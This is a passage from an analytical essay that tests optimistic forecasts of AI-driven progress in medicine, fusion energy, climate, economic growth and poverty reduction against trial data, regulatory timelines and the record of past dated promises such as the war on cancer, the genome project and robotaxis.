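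Ageing has the same problem in a more extreme form, so researchers look for substitute measures that change quickly. Insilico measured proteins in the blood of 42 patients from the rentosertib trial and applied six "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's biological age from such measurements. All six estimated that the patients had become biologically younger within 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026).

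The agreement between the six clocks is interesting, but they aren't independent confirmations, because they all used the same patients' blood. These patients also had a serious lung disease, so the proteins may have changed because the disease improved. Nobody knows whether people whose measured age falls live longer. Doctors have been badly wrong about substitute measures before. In the 1980s, they gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed sure to save lives. A 1989 trial report found that patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than those on a placebo.

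Researchers can use stored blood from old studies to compare an aging clock's readings with how long people lived, but not to find out whether a new drug that lowers the reading also delays death.

### Changes in the rules

American regulators have made several changes since 2025 that could save time. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some animal tests of antibodies with laboratory and computer models. That June it introduced priority vouchers, promising a review in one to two months. In February 2026 its leaders said that one main trial, rather than two, would become the normal requirement. Companies often run both trials at the same time, as Takeda did, so that change probably saves more money than time.

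Real-time trials could matter more. Normally a company finishes a trial, then checks and analyses the data before sending them to the FDA. In a real-time trial, the FDA sees results and safety signals while the trial is still running. The FDA has started two such trials and planned a larger pilot for summer 2026, according to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026). If this works, companies could move from one phase to the next with much less delay.

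The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have also issued ten principles for using AI in drug development. These cover how companies should present AI-based evidence, but they don't allow companies to skip a phase of clinical trials.

For the candidate chosen in January 2027, a one-to-two-month review would save about ten months. If real-time data also halved two 15-month gaps between phases, like the one after rentosertib's phase 2a trial, the total saving would be about two years, and approval would come in late 2033 or early 2034 instead of January 2036. This is the optimistic case, because few drugs get a voucher and companies also use those gaps to raise money and recruit hospitals. Patients in a trial like rentosertib's would still have to take the pill for a year.

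### What could reach patients by 2030 and 2035

Almost every drug that will be approved by the end of 2030 is already in human trials. The FDA's main drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to PharmaCompass. At about 50 a year, it would approve about 200 from 2027 through 2030, and about 450 from 2027 through 2035.

Many of these will be improved treatments for diseases that can already be treated. In 2025, 20 of the 46 had a new mechanism. At that rate, about 90 drugs with a new mechanism would arrive by the end of 2030 and about 200 by the end of 2035. Even if each treated a different rare disease, which won't happen, they would cover little more than 1% of the roughly 7,000 rare diseases by 2030 and about 3% by 2035. If approvals doubled from 2031, the 2035 share would be about 4%.

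The share of sick people who benefit could be much larger, because a few diseases affect so many. One good drug for Alzheimer's would help more patients than a hundred for the rarest conditions, so the number of approvals can't predict how many people will benefit. But most patients helped by new drugs by 2030 will probably have conditions that doctors can already partly treat, such as psoriasis, asthma and common cancers.

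Drugs that could be described as AI-designed will be a small part of the total. The Business Times estimated that 15 to 20 of them would enter pivotal trials in 2026, the large trials that companies use to seek approval. At the FDA's pass rate for phase 3, about five would succeed, most of them around 2030 or soon after. If 10 to 20% of all 175 programmes eventually won approval, that would be 18 to 35 drugs, or 4 to 8% of the 450 expected by the end of 2035. The number may be lower, because some of the 175 have already failed.

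AI has little time left to discover drugs that could be approved by the end of 2035. If development takes as long as the FDA's upper figures, a company has to choose a candidate by the end of 2026 to meet that date. If the new rules save two years, it has until the end of 2028, and a drug that moves as fast as osimertinib could start as late as spring 2032. So if powerful AI arrived in 2030, its first medicines could reach patients by 2035 only if they worked so well and so quickly that doctors could see the benefit within months. That is conceivable for some cancers and infections, but not for a drug meant to double the human lifespan.

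## Energy, climate, food and poverty: building and distribution

After a regulator approves a drug, someone still has to get it to village clinics. Clean energy and ending poverty depend even more on the work that follows a discovery, because people have to build power lines across other people's land and deliver services to billions of households. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis schedule energy, climate and food last, in 2032 to 2035.

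### Net energy is not yet net electricity

A fusion experiment achieves net energy gain when Q, the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that heats the fuel, is above 1. Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), that only the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has achieved this. In December 2022 the laboratory's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target that released 3.15, so Q was about 1.5. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly 100 times what the fusion released.

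A power plant needs a much higher Q. Suppose it turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and half the electricity that goes into its heaters reaches the fuel. Each unit of heating then costs two units of electricity, so the plant makes more than its heaters use only if

$$0.4\,(Q+1) > 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q > 4.$$

A fusion plant with a Q of exactly 4 would have no electricity left to run its magnets and pumps or to supply customers. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) designed its SPARC demonstration machine to exceed a Q of 10, but SPARC won't generate electricity. ARC, the power plant planned to follow it, would turn about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts for the grid, according to CFS (2026).

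The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) lists materials and fuel among the remaining gaps. Most designs fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, in a reaction that releases fast neutrons. The neutrons knock atoms out of place in the surrounding walls, and engineers have no test facility that reproduces the years of bombardment expected in a plant.

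Tritium is also scarce. A plant with 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power would burn about 60 kilograms in a year of continuous operation, which is more than the world's civilian stock. The plant would therefore have to make its own by surrounding the fuel with a "blanket" of lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Nobody has run a blanket that makes tritium as fast as a power plant would burn it.

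Fusion fuel should be cheap, so the price of the electricity would depend mostly on how much the plant costs to build and how often it has to shut down to replace its walls. Nobody can know either until a plant has run for a few years. It would also take about 150 plants like ARC to power the world's data centres alone. They used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, and ARC would generate about 3.2 TWh a year if it ran 90% of the time.

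### When the first plants are due

Helion, a company in Washington State, has promised fusion electricity sooner than anyone else. Under a contract announced in 2023, its plant for Microsoft is due to start by 2028 and to reach at least 50 megawatts within a year, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*. Sam Altman, who forecast abundant energy in the 2030s, invested $375 million in Helion in 2021.

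Helion has started building its fusion plant and received state licences for it in June 2026 (Shanahan, 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant*). The physics is further behind than the construction. Helion plans to burn helium-3, which largely avoids the need for a tritium supply but requires hotter fuel. Its prototype had reached 150 million degrees Celsius by spring 2026, but the company says it needs 250 to 300 million for commercial operation. Its chief executive, David Kirtley, said Helion was on track for 2028, "but I worry about it" (The Spokesman-Review, *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*). By September, Helion was hedging on when it would sell electricity (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). A week later, its latest funding round had still grown to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion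 funding round grows to $500M*).

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) aims to open ARC, the fusion power plant it plans to build in Virginia, in the early 2030s. Its marketing chief said in an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026) that the company would switch on SPARC, its test machine, in 2027. SPARC was about 80% complete in July, and the company had no update on the finishing date, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. Switching it on will only begin a series of increasingly powerful tests leading up to net energy, meaning a Q above 1. ARC's designers want data from those tests, so a delay to SPARC would probably delay ARC. If SPARC passed a Q of 1 in 2028 and ARC took another five years, the plant would open in 2033.

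The American government's roadmap is meant to support pilot plants and commercial fusion power a little later, in the mid-2030s. That timeline depends on partnerships and on money that Congress hasn't yet approved, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026). Chinese officials want an industrial prototype by 2035, POWER reports. If everything went well, a few fusion plants could be running by 2035. They would meet the "commercial operation" goal in *Solve Everything*, but they would supply a tiny share of the world's electricity.

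AI has already helped with one part of the problem, controlling the fuel. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a program in a simulator and then used it to control the 19 magnet coils of a real machine in Lausanne. The program held the plasma, the hot charged gas in which fusion happens, in several shapes, and at one point kept two separate plasmas going at once. Each run lasted only a couple of seconds. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI on a machine in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it.

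These are real achievements, and a fusion plant that lost control of its plasma less often would be cheaper to run. But confinement is only one of the six challenge areas in the Department of Energy's roadmap. AI could also suggest better wall materials, but engineers would still have to test them by bombarding them with neutrons for years.

### Emissions avoided and emissions caused

Countries can cut their emissions without fusion by using solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electric cars, which are already on sale. AI could help people adopt them sooner and use them better.

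Published estimates of how much AI could reduce emissions vary widely. In 2025 the economists Nicholas Stern and Mattia Romani and their colleagues estimated that AI could cut them by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or roughly 6 to 10% of today's greenhouse gas emissions. They looked at electricity, food and cars, and assumed among other things that AI would raise the output of wind and solar farms and speed up the switch to alternative proteins. The same year, the International Energy Agency estimated a cut of about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if existing AI applications were widely adopted, but added that nothing was yet driving adoption on that scale.

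By comparison, generating the 485 TWh of electricity that data centres use emits about 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at the world's average emissions per unit. AI accounts for only part of that, since data centres also run email, video and other online services. Even if data centres used twice as much electricity and it got no cleaner, the extra emissions would be much smaller than either estimate of the savings.

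That comparison favours AI, but data centres produce their emissions now, while the savings depend on the choices of millions of drivers, farmers and grid operators. The estimates also mostly leave out uses of AI that raise emissions, such as helping oil companies find and extract more oil.

Clean power projects also have to wait for permits and a grid connection. In the United States, a typical project that opened in the early 2000s started up less than two years after asking to connect to the grid. Recent ones have taken more than four years, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory also found that developers had built only about 13% of the capacity proposed between 2000 and 2019. Power lines can take even longer. Developers proposed SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and started building it in 2023.

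AI can shorten some of this, such as the engineering study that precedes a connection, which is mostly calculation. The Genesis Mission's grid target covers this sort of decision. A landowner's lawsuit is harder to speed up. Data centres also compete for the same connections. Microsoft's site near Helion's plant alone could use as much electricity as a medium-sized city, according to The Spokesman-Review.

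Amodei expects AI to make cutting emissions much cheaper, through better clean energy, carbon removal and laboratory-grown meat, and he thinks lower costs would remove many of the objections. That is plausible, but warming depends on all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so solutions that arrive later prevent less of it. Ten more years of emissions at about 40 billion tonnes a year would add nearly 0.2°C. The world was already 1.43°C above its pre-industrial temperature in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026).

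Ending emissions in 2035 would roughly stop further warming but not reverse it. Cooling the planet by 0.1°C would require removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The largest plant yet built to capture it from the air has a design capacity of 500,000 tonnes a year, so 10,000 such plants would take 44 years to remove that much.

### What 20% growth would do

Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year after powerful AI arrives, though he says this won't happen by default. Half the growth would come from better economic decisions, perhaps with "AI finance ministers and central bankers", and half from the spread of new technology. He thinks it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years, and lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level.

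An economy that grows 20% a year is $1.2^5 \approx 2.5$ times as large after five years and $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ times after ten. The table's starting incomes are Amodei's figure of $2,000 a head for sub-Saharan Africa and rough current figures elsewhere, with populations held constant.

| Starting income per head | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years to reach $75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (sub-Saharan Africa) | $5,000 | $12,400 | 20 |
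| $2,700 (India) | $6,700 | $16,700 | 18 |
| $5,000 (Indonesia) | $12,400 | $31,000 | 15 |
| $12,100 | $30,100 | $75,000 | 10 |

Africa would get close to China's level, a little over $13,000, in ten years but nowhere near it in five. Its population is also growing by about 2.5% a year. If that continued, income per head after ten years would be

$$2{,}000 \times \left(\frac{1.2}{1.025}\right)^{10} \approx \$9{,}700.$$

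The claim that developing countries would pass the United States in income holds only for those that start above about $12,000 per person, such as Mexico and Turkey. Amodei gives American income as $75,000, and most people in the developing world live in countries that would still be far below that after ten years.

Sustained rapid growth has happened before, but rarely. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades, and Amodei cites East Asian economies that matched that pace for shorter periods. In 2008, a commission led by the economist Michael Spence found that only 13 economies had ever sustained growth of at least 7% a year for 25 years.

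Some countries' economies have grown by more than 20% a year after finding oil. Guyana, with about 800,000 people, grew by at least 20% every year from 2020 to 2024. Equatorial Guinea also grew extremely fast after its oil discoveries in the 1990s, but a 2006 survey found that more than three quarters of its people were still poor, even though income per head had passed $10,000. Extremely fast growth is therefore possible, at least in a small country with a valuable export, but it doesn't necessarily reach the poor.

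Dollar incomes can rise faster than output, which is a point in Amodei's favour. China's income per head rose from about $1,000 in 2000 to about $4,500 in 2010, or roughly 17% a year, outpacing output because its currency strengthened and prices rose. An African country whose output grew by 10% a year might likewise appear to grow considerably faster in dollars.

Amodei's dream scenario counts some growth twice, though. It adds 10% growth from the spread of technology to the 10% that East Asian governments achieved, but they achieved theirs partly by bringing in foreign technology. They also relied on selling cheap manufactured goods to rich countries, and Amodei acknowledges that automation could make this harder for countries that haven't yet industrialized.

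Investment is another obstacle. Suppose a country has $3 of roads, buildings and machines for every $1 of yearly output. To grow 20% a year at that ratio, it must add capital worth 60% of its output each year (3 × 20%), besides replacing whatever wears out. China's investment was exceptional, and it peaked at about 45% of output. AI might let countries produce more with less capital, or foreign investors might supply the money, but poor countries with weak courts and high corruption have trouble attracting them.

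Economists who have looked at AI and growth mostly expect much less than 20% a year. Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). They noted that becoming "10 times richer in 15 years" would take growth of 16.6% a year. RAND modelled an upper bound in which AI can fully replace human workers, and found annual growth 3.8 percentage points higher, on average, than if AI only assisted people. If an African economy growing by 4% got all of that increase, it would grow by about 8%. Poor countries may gain more than either estimate suggests, because they can copy what rich ones have already invented, but 20% is far above both.

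Ending extreme poverty takes far less growth than catching up with American incomes. The World Bank sets the extreme poverty line at $3 a day, and someone who lives on $1.50 would reach it in about ten years if their income rose by 7% a year. Several East Asian countries grew at roughly that rate, but income per head in sub-Saharan Africa has barely risen in the past decade.

### The goals that governments set for 2030

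In 2015, United Nations members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, including ending extreme poverty and hunger. The goals are a useful check on the roadmaps because statisticians have tracked progress toward them for a decade.

In its 2026 assessment, the United Nations had enough data to judge 139 of the targets under the Sustainable Development Goals. Of these, 36% were on track or making moderate progress, 49% were moving too slowly and 15% had fallen below where they started. The SDG Transformation Center, which gives less credit for moderate progress, counts only 16.5% of targets as on track in its *Sustainable Development Report 2026* and expects the world to miss all 17 goals at current rates.

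About 10% of people live in extreme poverty in 2026, down only three percentage points from 2015, and the UN projects about 9% for 2030, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. About 2.3 billion people don't have reliable access to enough food, and hunger remains worse than in 2015. Some of the causes have little to do with technology. The foreword to the UN report cites debt, falling aid and conflict, including a war in the Middle East that has disrupted shipments of fertilizer and food.

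Electricity now reaches 92% of people, and internet access has risen from 40% to 74%, which should make AI services much easier to deliver. Nearly a billion people gained safe drinking water between 2015 and 2024, but 2.1 billion still don't have it. At that pace, reaching them all would take until about 2043, even with no population growth. The world will therefore probably miss Wissner-Gross and Diamandis's 2035 deadline for tap water, which is their own standard.

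### From the first patient to the poorest

Amodei guesses that half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years. This is easier to test because health agencies have recorded how quickly earlier inventions spread. The approximate dates below come from coverage estimates by the World Health Organization, UNICEF and UNAIDS.

| Product | First approved or widely used | Reached half the people who should get it, worldwide | Delay |
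|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine | Early 1980s | Mid-2000s | More than 20 years |
| Combination drugs for HIV | 1996 | 2016 | 20 years |
| Pneumococcal vaccine for infants | 2000 | 2020 | 20 years |
| Rotavirus vaccine | 2006 | 2022 | 16 years |

All four took longer than Amodei's ten years, even though these are world averages that include rich countries. Price is only part of the reason. In 2000 a year's HIV treatment cost more than $10,000, and in 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered it for about $350. Treatment still took another 15 years to reach half the people who needed it, because governments and donors had to pay for tests, clinics and staff as well as pills. Covid vaccines arrived faster than any of these, but a year after the first approvals fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

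Amodei's ten-year window may be tighter than it looks, because it has to cover invention and trials as well as distribution. A vaccine approved in the seventh year would have three years left to reach half the people who need it.

The delay appears to be shrinking. American regulators approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months, in June 2025, and the first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. Donors had agreed in advance to pay for doses, but their initial plan covered only about two million people over three years, so the drug was not yet widely available. The United Nations reports that government aid also fell by a record 23% in 2025. AI can't easily replace that money, though it could, as Amodei hopes, help health ministries spend what remains on the most effective programmes.

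He also suggests avoiding much of the distribution problem by changing the mosquitoes that carry disease. One form of this has already worked in a trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, where researchers released mosquitoes infected with a bacterium that blocks the dengue virus. Districts that received them had 77% fewer dengue cases. A gene drive, which spreads a chosen gene through a wild population, could go further and wipe out a malaria-carrying species. Only a few people are needed for such a release, but a single government can stop it. In August 2025, Burkina Faso shut down a leading gene drive research project.

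Food aid and farming also have fast and slow parts. Amodei hopes for a second Green Revolution. The first raised harvests in Asia and Latin America from the 1960s with new seeds, fertilizer and irrigation. New seeds take several seasons to test and multiply, and farmers in much of Africa still can't afford enough fertilizer for existing seeds. Information can reach farmers much faster. In 2025 India's government texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, which could help them decide when to plant.

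### AI in a classroom and a clinic

A few trials have measured how AI already affects people in poor countries. In 2024, World Bank researchers ran a six-week after-school course in Edo State, Nigeria, where secondary school students practised English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. Students chosen by lottery for the course scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test than those who weren't, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching rather than the chatbot.

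OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested a program that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The trial covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program. But those clinicians' patients weren't clearly more likely to say they felt better afterwards. OpenAI also helped run this study of its own technology.

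Clinicians often ignored the warnings at first, and Penda had to coach them to respond. Before the trial, Penda already had computers, electronic records and a stock of medicines, which many rural clinics lack.

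## How earlier dated promises turned out

Skeptics say that people have been promising to end cancer since 1971, while optimists cite the eradication of smallpox and the Moon landing. Either side can support its case by choosing its own examples, so a fair comparison needs both kept and broken promises.

### The war on cancer

In 1970 Congress passed a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. The National Cancer Act of 1971, which began the "war on cancer", set no date but raised similar hopes. In *Eliminating Suffering and Death from Cancer by 2015* (2003), Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the National Cancer Institute, wrote that the 1971 goal of a cure had been "really just a dream". He thought the new goal in the title could be achieved in 12 years because cancer was "no longer mysterious".

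Von Eschenbach also wrote that the goal was "not a promise", but people soon treated it as a schedule. In *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, he recalled a senator asking him in 2005 how much it would cost to reach it five years sooner. In January 2006 he still considered it "within our grasp", according to the National Cancer Institute's *The NCI Strategic Plan for Leading the Nation* (2006). Harold Varmus, a later NCI director, told Big Think that the goal had no basis in reality. In MedPage Today's *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016), published a year after the deadline, von Eschenbach called his statement the biggest mistake of his life, though he blamed how he had presented the idea rather than the idea itself.

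When he set the goal, cancer was killing more than 500,000 Americans a year, according to CancerNetwork's *Progress With a Purpose*. American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) projects 626,140 deaths for 2026. But the population has grown and aged, so the death rate is a fairer measure, and it fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023. Five-year survival rose from about half of patients in the mid-1970s to 70% of those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. Survival figures can rise just because doctors find tumours earlier, so the lower death rate is better evidence of progress. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) estimates that the decline in the death rate has averted 4.8 million deaths, and credits less smoking and earlier detection as well as better treatment.

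A 34% fall over 32 years averages 1.3% a year, slower than the 2% Amodei extrapolates. At 1.3% a year, the 95% cut he hopes for would take about 230 years.

### One genome, two deadlines

On 26 June 2000, President Clinton announced that scientists had finished a first survey of the human genome and said they would complete a virtually error-free draft in less than three years (Clinton, 2000, *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome*). He also said that "in coming years" doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer. He ended by joking about a time when "we're all living to be 150", a lifespan that Amodei now forecasts seriously. Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, gave a date for the medical claims, predicting a "complete transformation" in perhaps 15 or 20 years, or by 2015 to 2020, according to Berkowitz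 (2020), in *Why Sequencing the Human Genome Failed to Produce Big Breakthroughs in Disease*.

Human Genome Project scientists met their original technical deadline two years early. They published the sequence in April 2003, according to *Informing the Design of Direct-to-Consumer Interactive Personal Genomics Reports*, but it had gaps, about 8% of the genome, that another team filled only in 2022.

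The medical transformation didn't arrive on time. *Evidence-Based Genetic Education of Non-Genetic-Expert Physicians* reports that ten years after the announcement, Collins concluded there had been no revolution yet, only a few powerful cancer drugs and predictive tests for a dozen conditions. Craig Venter, whose company had raced the public project, told a reporter in 2014 that "we all would have hoped" for faster progress, according to Lincoln Daily News.

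Sturdy (2025), in *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, explains what went wrong. Researchers had expected a fairly small number of common genetic variants to account for much of the inherited risk of diseases such as heart disease. In 2007 a British consortium compared patients who had one of seven common diseases with people who didn't. It found 24 places in the genome with strong statistical links to disease, but each raised the risk too little to help doctors predict who would fall ill. A later search for rarer variants with large effects found few. British policy then turned to rare diseases and cancer, where sequencing has led to new diagnoses and treatments. Sturdy judges that the benefits so far have been mostly modest or limited to small groups of patients.

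### Radiologists and robotaxis

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten, and both dates have now passed.

Hinton was partly right about the technology. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. But American hospitals still offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. According to a recent Fortune headline, the San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 imaging technicians, but this is weaker evidence because technicians run the scanners and don't interpret the images. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and faster reading can lead doctors to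 order more scans. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

Promises about self-driving cars missed by very different amounts. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, about three years late. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla started its service in June 2025, in one city, with a small number of cars and an employee in each. A working service in one place would have been enough to meet Brin's forecast, but Musk's required mass deployment.

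### Reid's 55-year pattern

Jeffrey Reid co-founded the Regeneron Genetics Center, which sequences DNA to find drug targets. In *Only a Constellation of Stars* (2026), he calls Isomorphic's aim of solving all disease the latest in a 55-year pattern of cure-all promises from respected institutions. The title comes from Clinton, who imagined that our grandchildren might know the word "cancer" only as a constellation. Reid thinks none of these promises came true, though most led to "real, albeit mundane progress". The promises of 1971, 2000 and 2003 fit that description, although "mundane" seems to understate 4.8 million averted deaths.

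He blames incentives more than character, and contrasts Isomorphic with his own centre. The centre's 2014 announcement promised only to expand the use of human genetics in defining disease targets and to improve drug development, which he says outsiders can audit. The centre has since given Regeneron more than 40 drug targets and programmes, and one of its targets inspired a drug approved in 2021. That is a good record, but the promise to "improve" drug development had no number or date, so the centre could hardly have failed to keep it.

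Reid's pattern of failed promises is good evidence against "solving all disease" by 2035, but much weaker evidence against curing a particular cancer by then. A promise to cure everything fails if a single disease remains, so such promises will keep failing even if medicine does very well.

### Goals that people met

President Kennedy said in May 1961 that Americans should land on the Moon by the end of the decade, and they did in July 1969. The programme cost about $25 billion and employed about 400,000 people at its peak.

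Smallpox eradication was far cheaper. The World Health Organization (WHO) campaign cost about $300 million. It began in 1967, with a ten-year deadline, in about 30 countries where the disease was still spreading. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, ten months after the deadline. WHO's members had adopted the same goal in 1959, with much the same vaccine but very little money, and had made slow progress.

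In 2011 the U.S. Department of Energy set out to cut the cost of electricity from large solar plants from more than 25 cents per kilowatt-hour to 6 cents by 2020. The industry met that target in 2017. The department can claim only part of the credit, since German subsidies and Chinese factories did much to bring down the price of panels.

### AI tests that fell early

Forecasters have often been too cautious about AI itself. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) estimated how soon AI would reach certain scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results.

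| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In late 2025 the median expert on another panel predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% was five problems, and earlier models had together already solved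 three.

Mathematics may have moved even faster. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations.

General pessimism doesn't explain these errors, because the people in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about clean technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured about 10,000. Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that when forecasts in that tournament overestimated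 progress, they tended to do so by a wide margin.

### What the successes had in common

Four explanations seem plausible: a single measurable endpoint, a method already understood, enough money, and few people who had to change their behaviour. The table also includes the campaign to eradicate polio, which WHO's members launched in 1988 with a deadline of 2000.

| Goal | Measurable endpoint | Known method | Enough money | Few people had to change | Result |
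|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing by 1970 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Human genome by 2005 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Two years early |
| Solar power at 6 cents by 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Three years early |
| Smallpox eradicated in ten years | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ten months late |
| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Earlier than forecast |
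| Polio eradicated by 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Missed by at least 25 years |
| No cancer deaths by 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Missed |
| Medicine transformed by 2020 | No | No | Yes | No | Missed |
| AI in place of radiologists by 2026 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Missed |
| A million robotaxis in 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Missed |

Funding explains little about which promises were kept. The NCI had a budget of $4 billion a year when von Eschenbach set his goal, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Says Goal To End Suffering By 2015 Feasible*. Adjusted for inflation, the whole smallpox campaign cost about as much as the NCI spent in four months. But the failed 1959 attempt to eradicate smallpox suggests that a good plan can fail with too little money.

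Every promise that was kept had a measurable endpoint, partly because nobody can show that they met a goal without one. But a measurable endpoint isn't enough, since the missed goals for cancer deaths and robotaxis were measurable too.

The successes and failures differ most clearly in how many people had to change their behaviour. All the failures needed many people to change, and smallpox eradication was the only success that did. Nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed an obvious rash, so vaccinators could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so most carriers look healthy, and vaccinators have to reach almost every child, including those in war zones.

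Whether a method was already known predicts nearly as well which promises were kept, with two exceptions. Health workers had good polio vaccines and have cut cases by more than 99%, but the wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. AI models won Olympiad gold even though nobody knew in 2022 how to build one that would. Developers could find out by trial and error, because each attempt took few resources and they could score it quickly.

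People are poor judges of whether they have a known method. Von Eschenbach thought he had one in 2003, and the genome researchers had a reasonable theory of common disease that turned out to be wrong. A stricter test is whether anyone had already done the same thing on a smaller scale. Smallpox eradication meets this test because Europe and North America had eliminated the disease before 1967. When Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, the only American who had been to space had spent a few minutes there, so that goal does not meet it.

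Ten well-known cases are also a poor sample. Replacing the Moon landing with WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955 and ended in failure in 1969, would make the record look worse. A better study would choose several agencies and examine every dated goal they set in a given period, including forgotten ones.

### "This time AI does the research"

Optimists can reasonably reply that AI wasn't doing the research in any of these older cases. Forecasts of AI mathematics that relied on past experience were badly wrong, and a history of medicine without AI may mislead in the same way. Medicine has also changed enormously without dated promises. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) reports that infections caused about a third of American deaths in 1900. Cleaner water and better housing greatly reduced these deaths before antibiotics arrived.

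However, earlier optimists also had a new tool that was supposed to make the difference. Von Eschenbach's 2003 plan included rapid testing of ideas by computer and a web of linked research data. Gene sequencing is the closest precedent, because one step in research became vastly cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $2.7 billion in 2003 to about $5,000 in 2013. The first figure includes the cost of inventing the methods, so the true fall was smaller, roughly ten-thousandfold. Even so, the transformation Collins predicted had not happened by 2020.

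Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, doubts that AI would help merely by supplying the judgment to use sequencing data. He coined the term "Eroom's law" for the finding that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, even as the tools improved. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he argues that AI trained on data from poor biological models will only produce wrong answers faster. For example, if treatments that cure mice usually fail in people, using AI to find a thousand more of them would bring researchers little closer to a medicine.

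The optimists' reply is strongest where ignorance caused the failure. Robotaxis needed better AI, and more capable researchers would probably have found some cancer drugs sooner. In genomics, they might have discovered by 2003 instead of 2007 that common diseases have many small genetic causes, but that wouldn't have produced the cures. They could have done little about polio, because vaccinators already knew what to do but couldn't reach the children.

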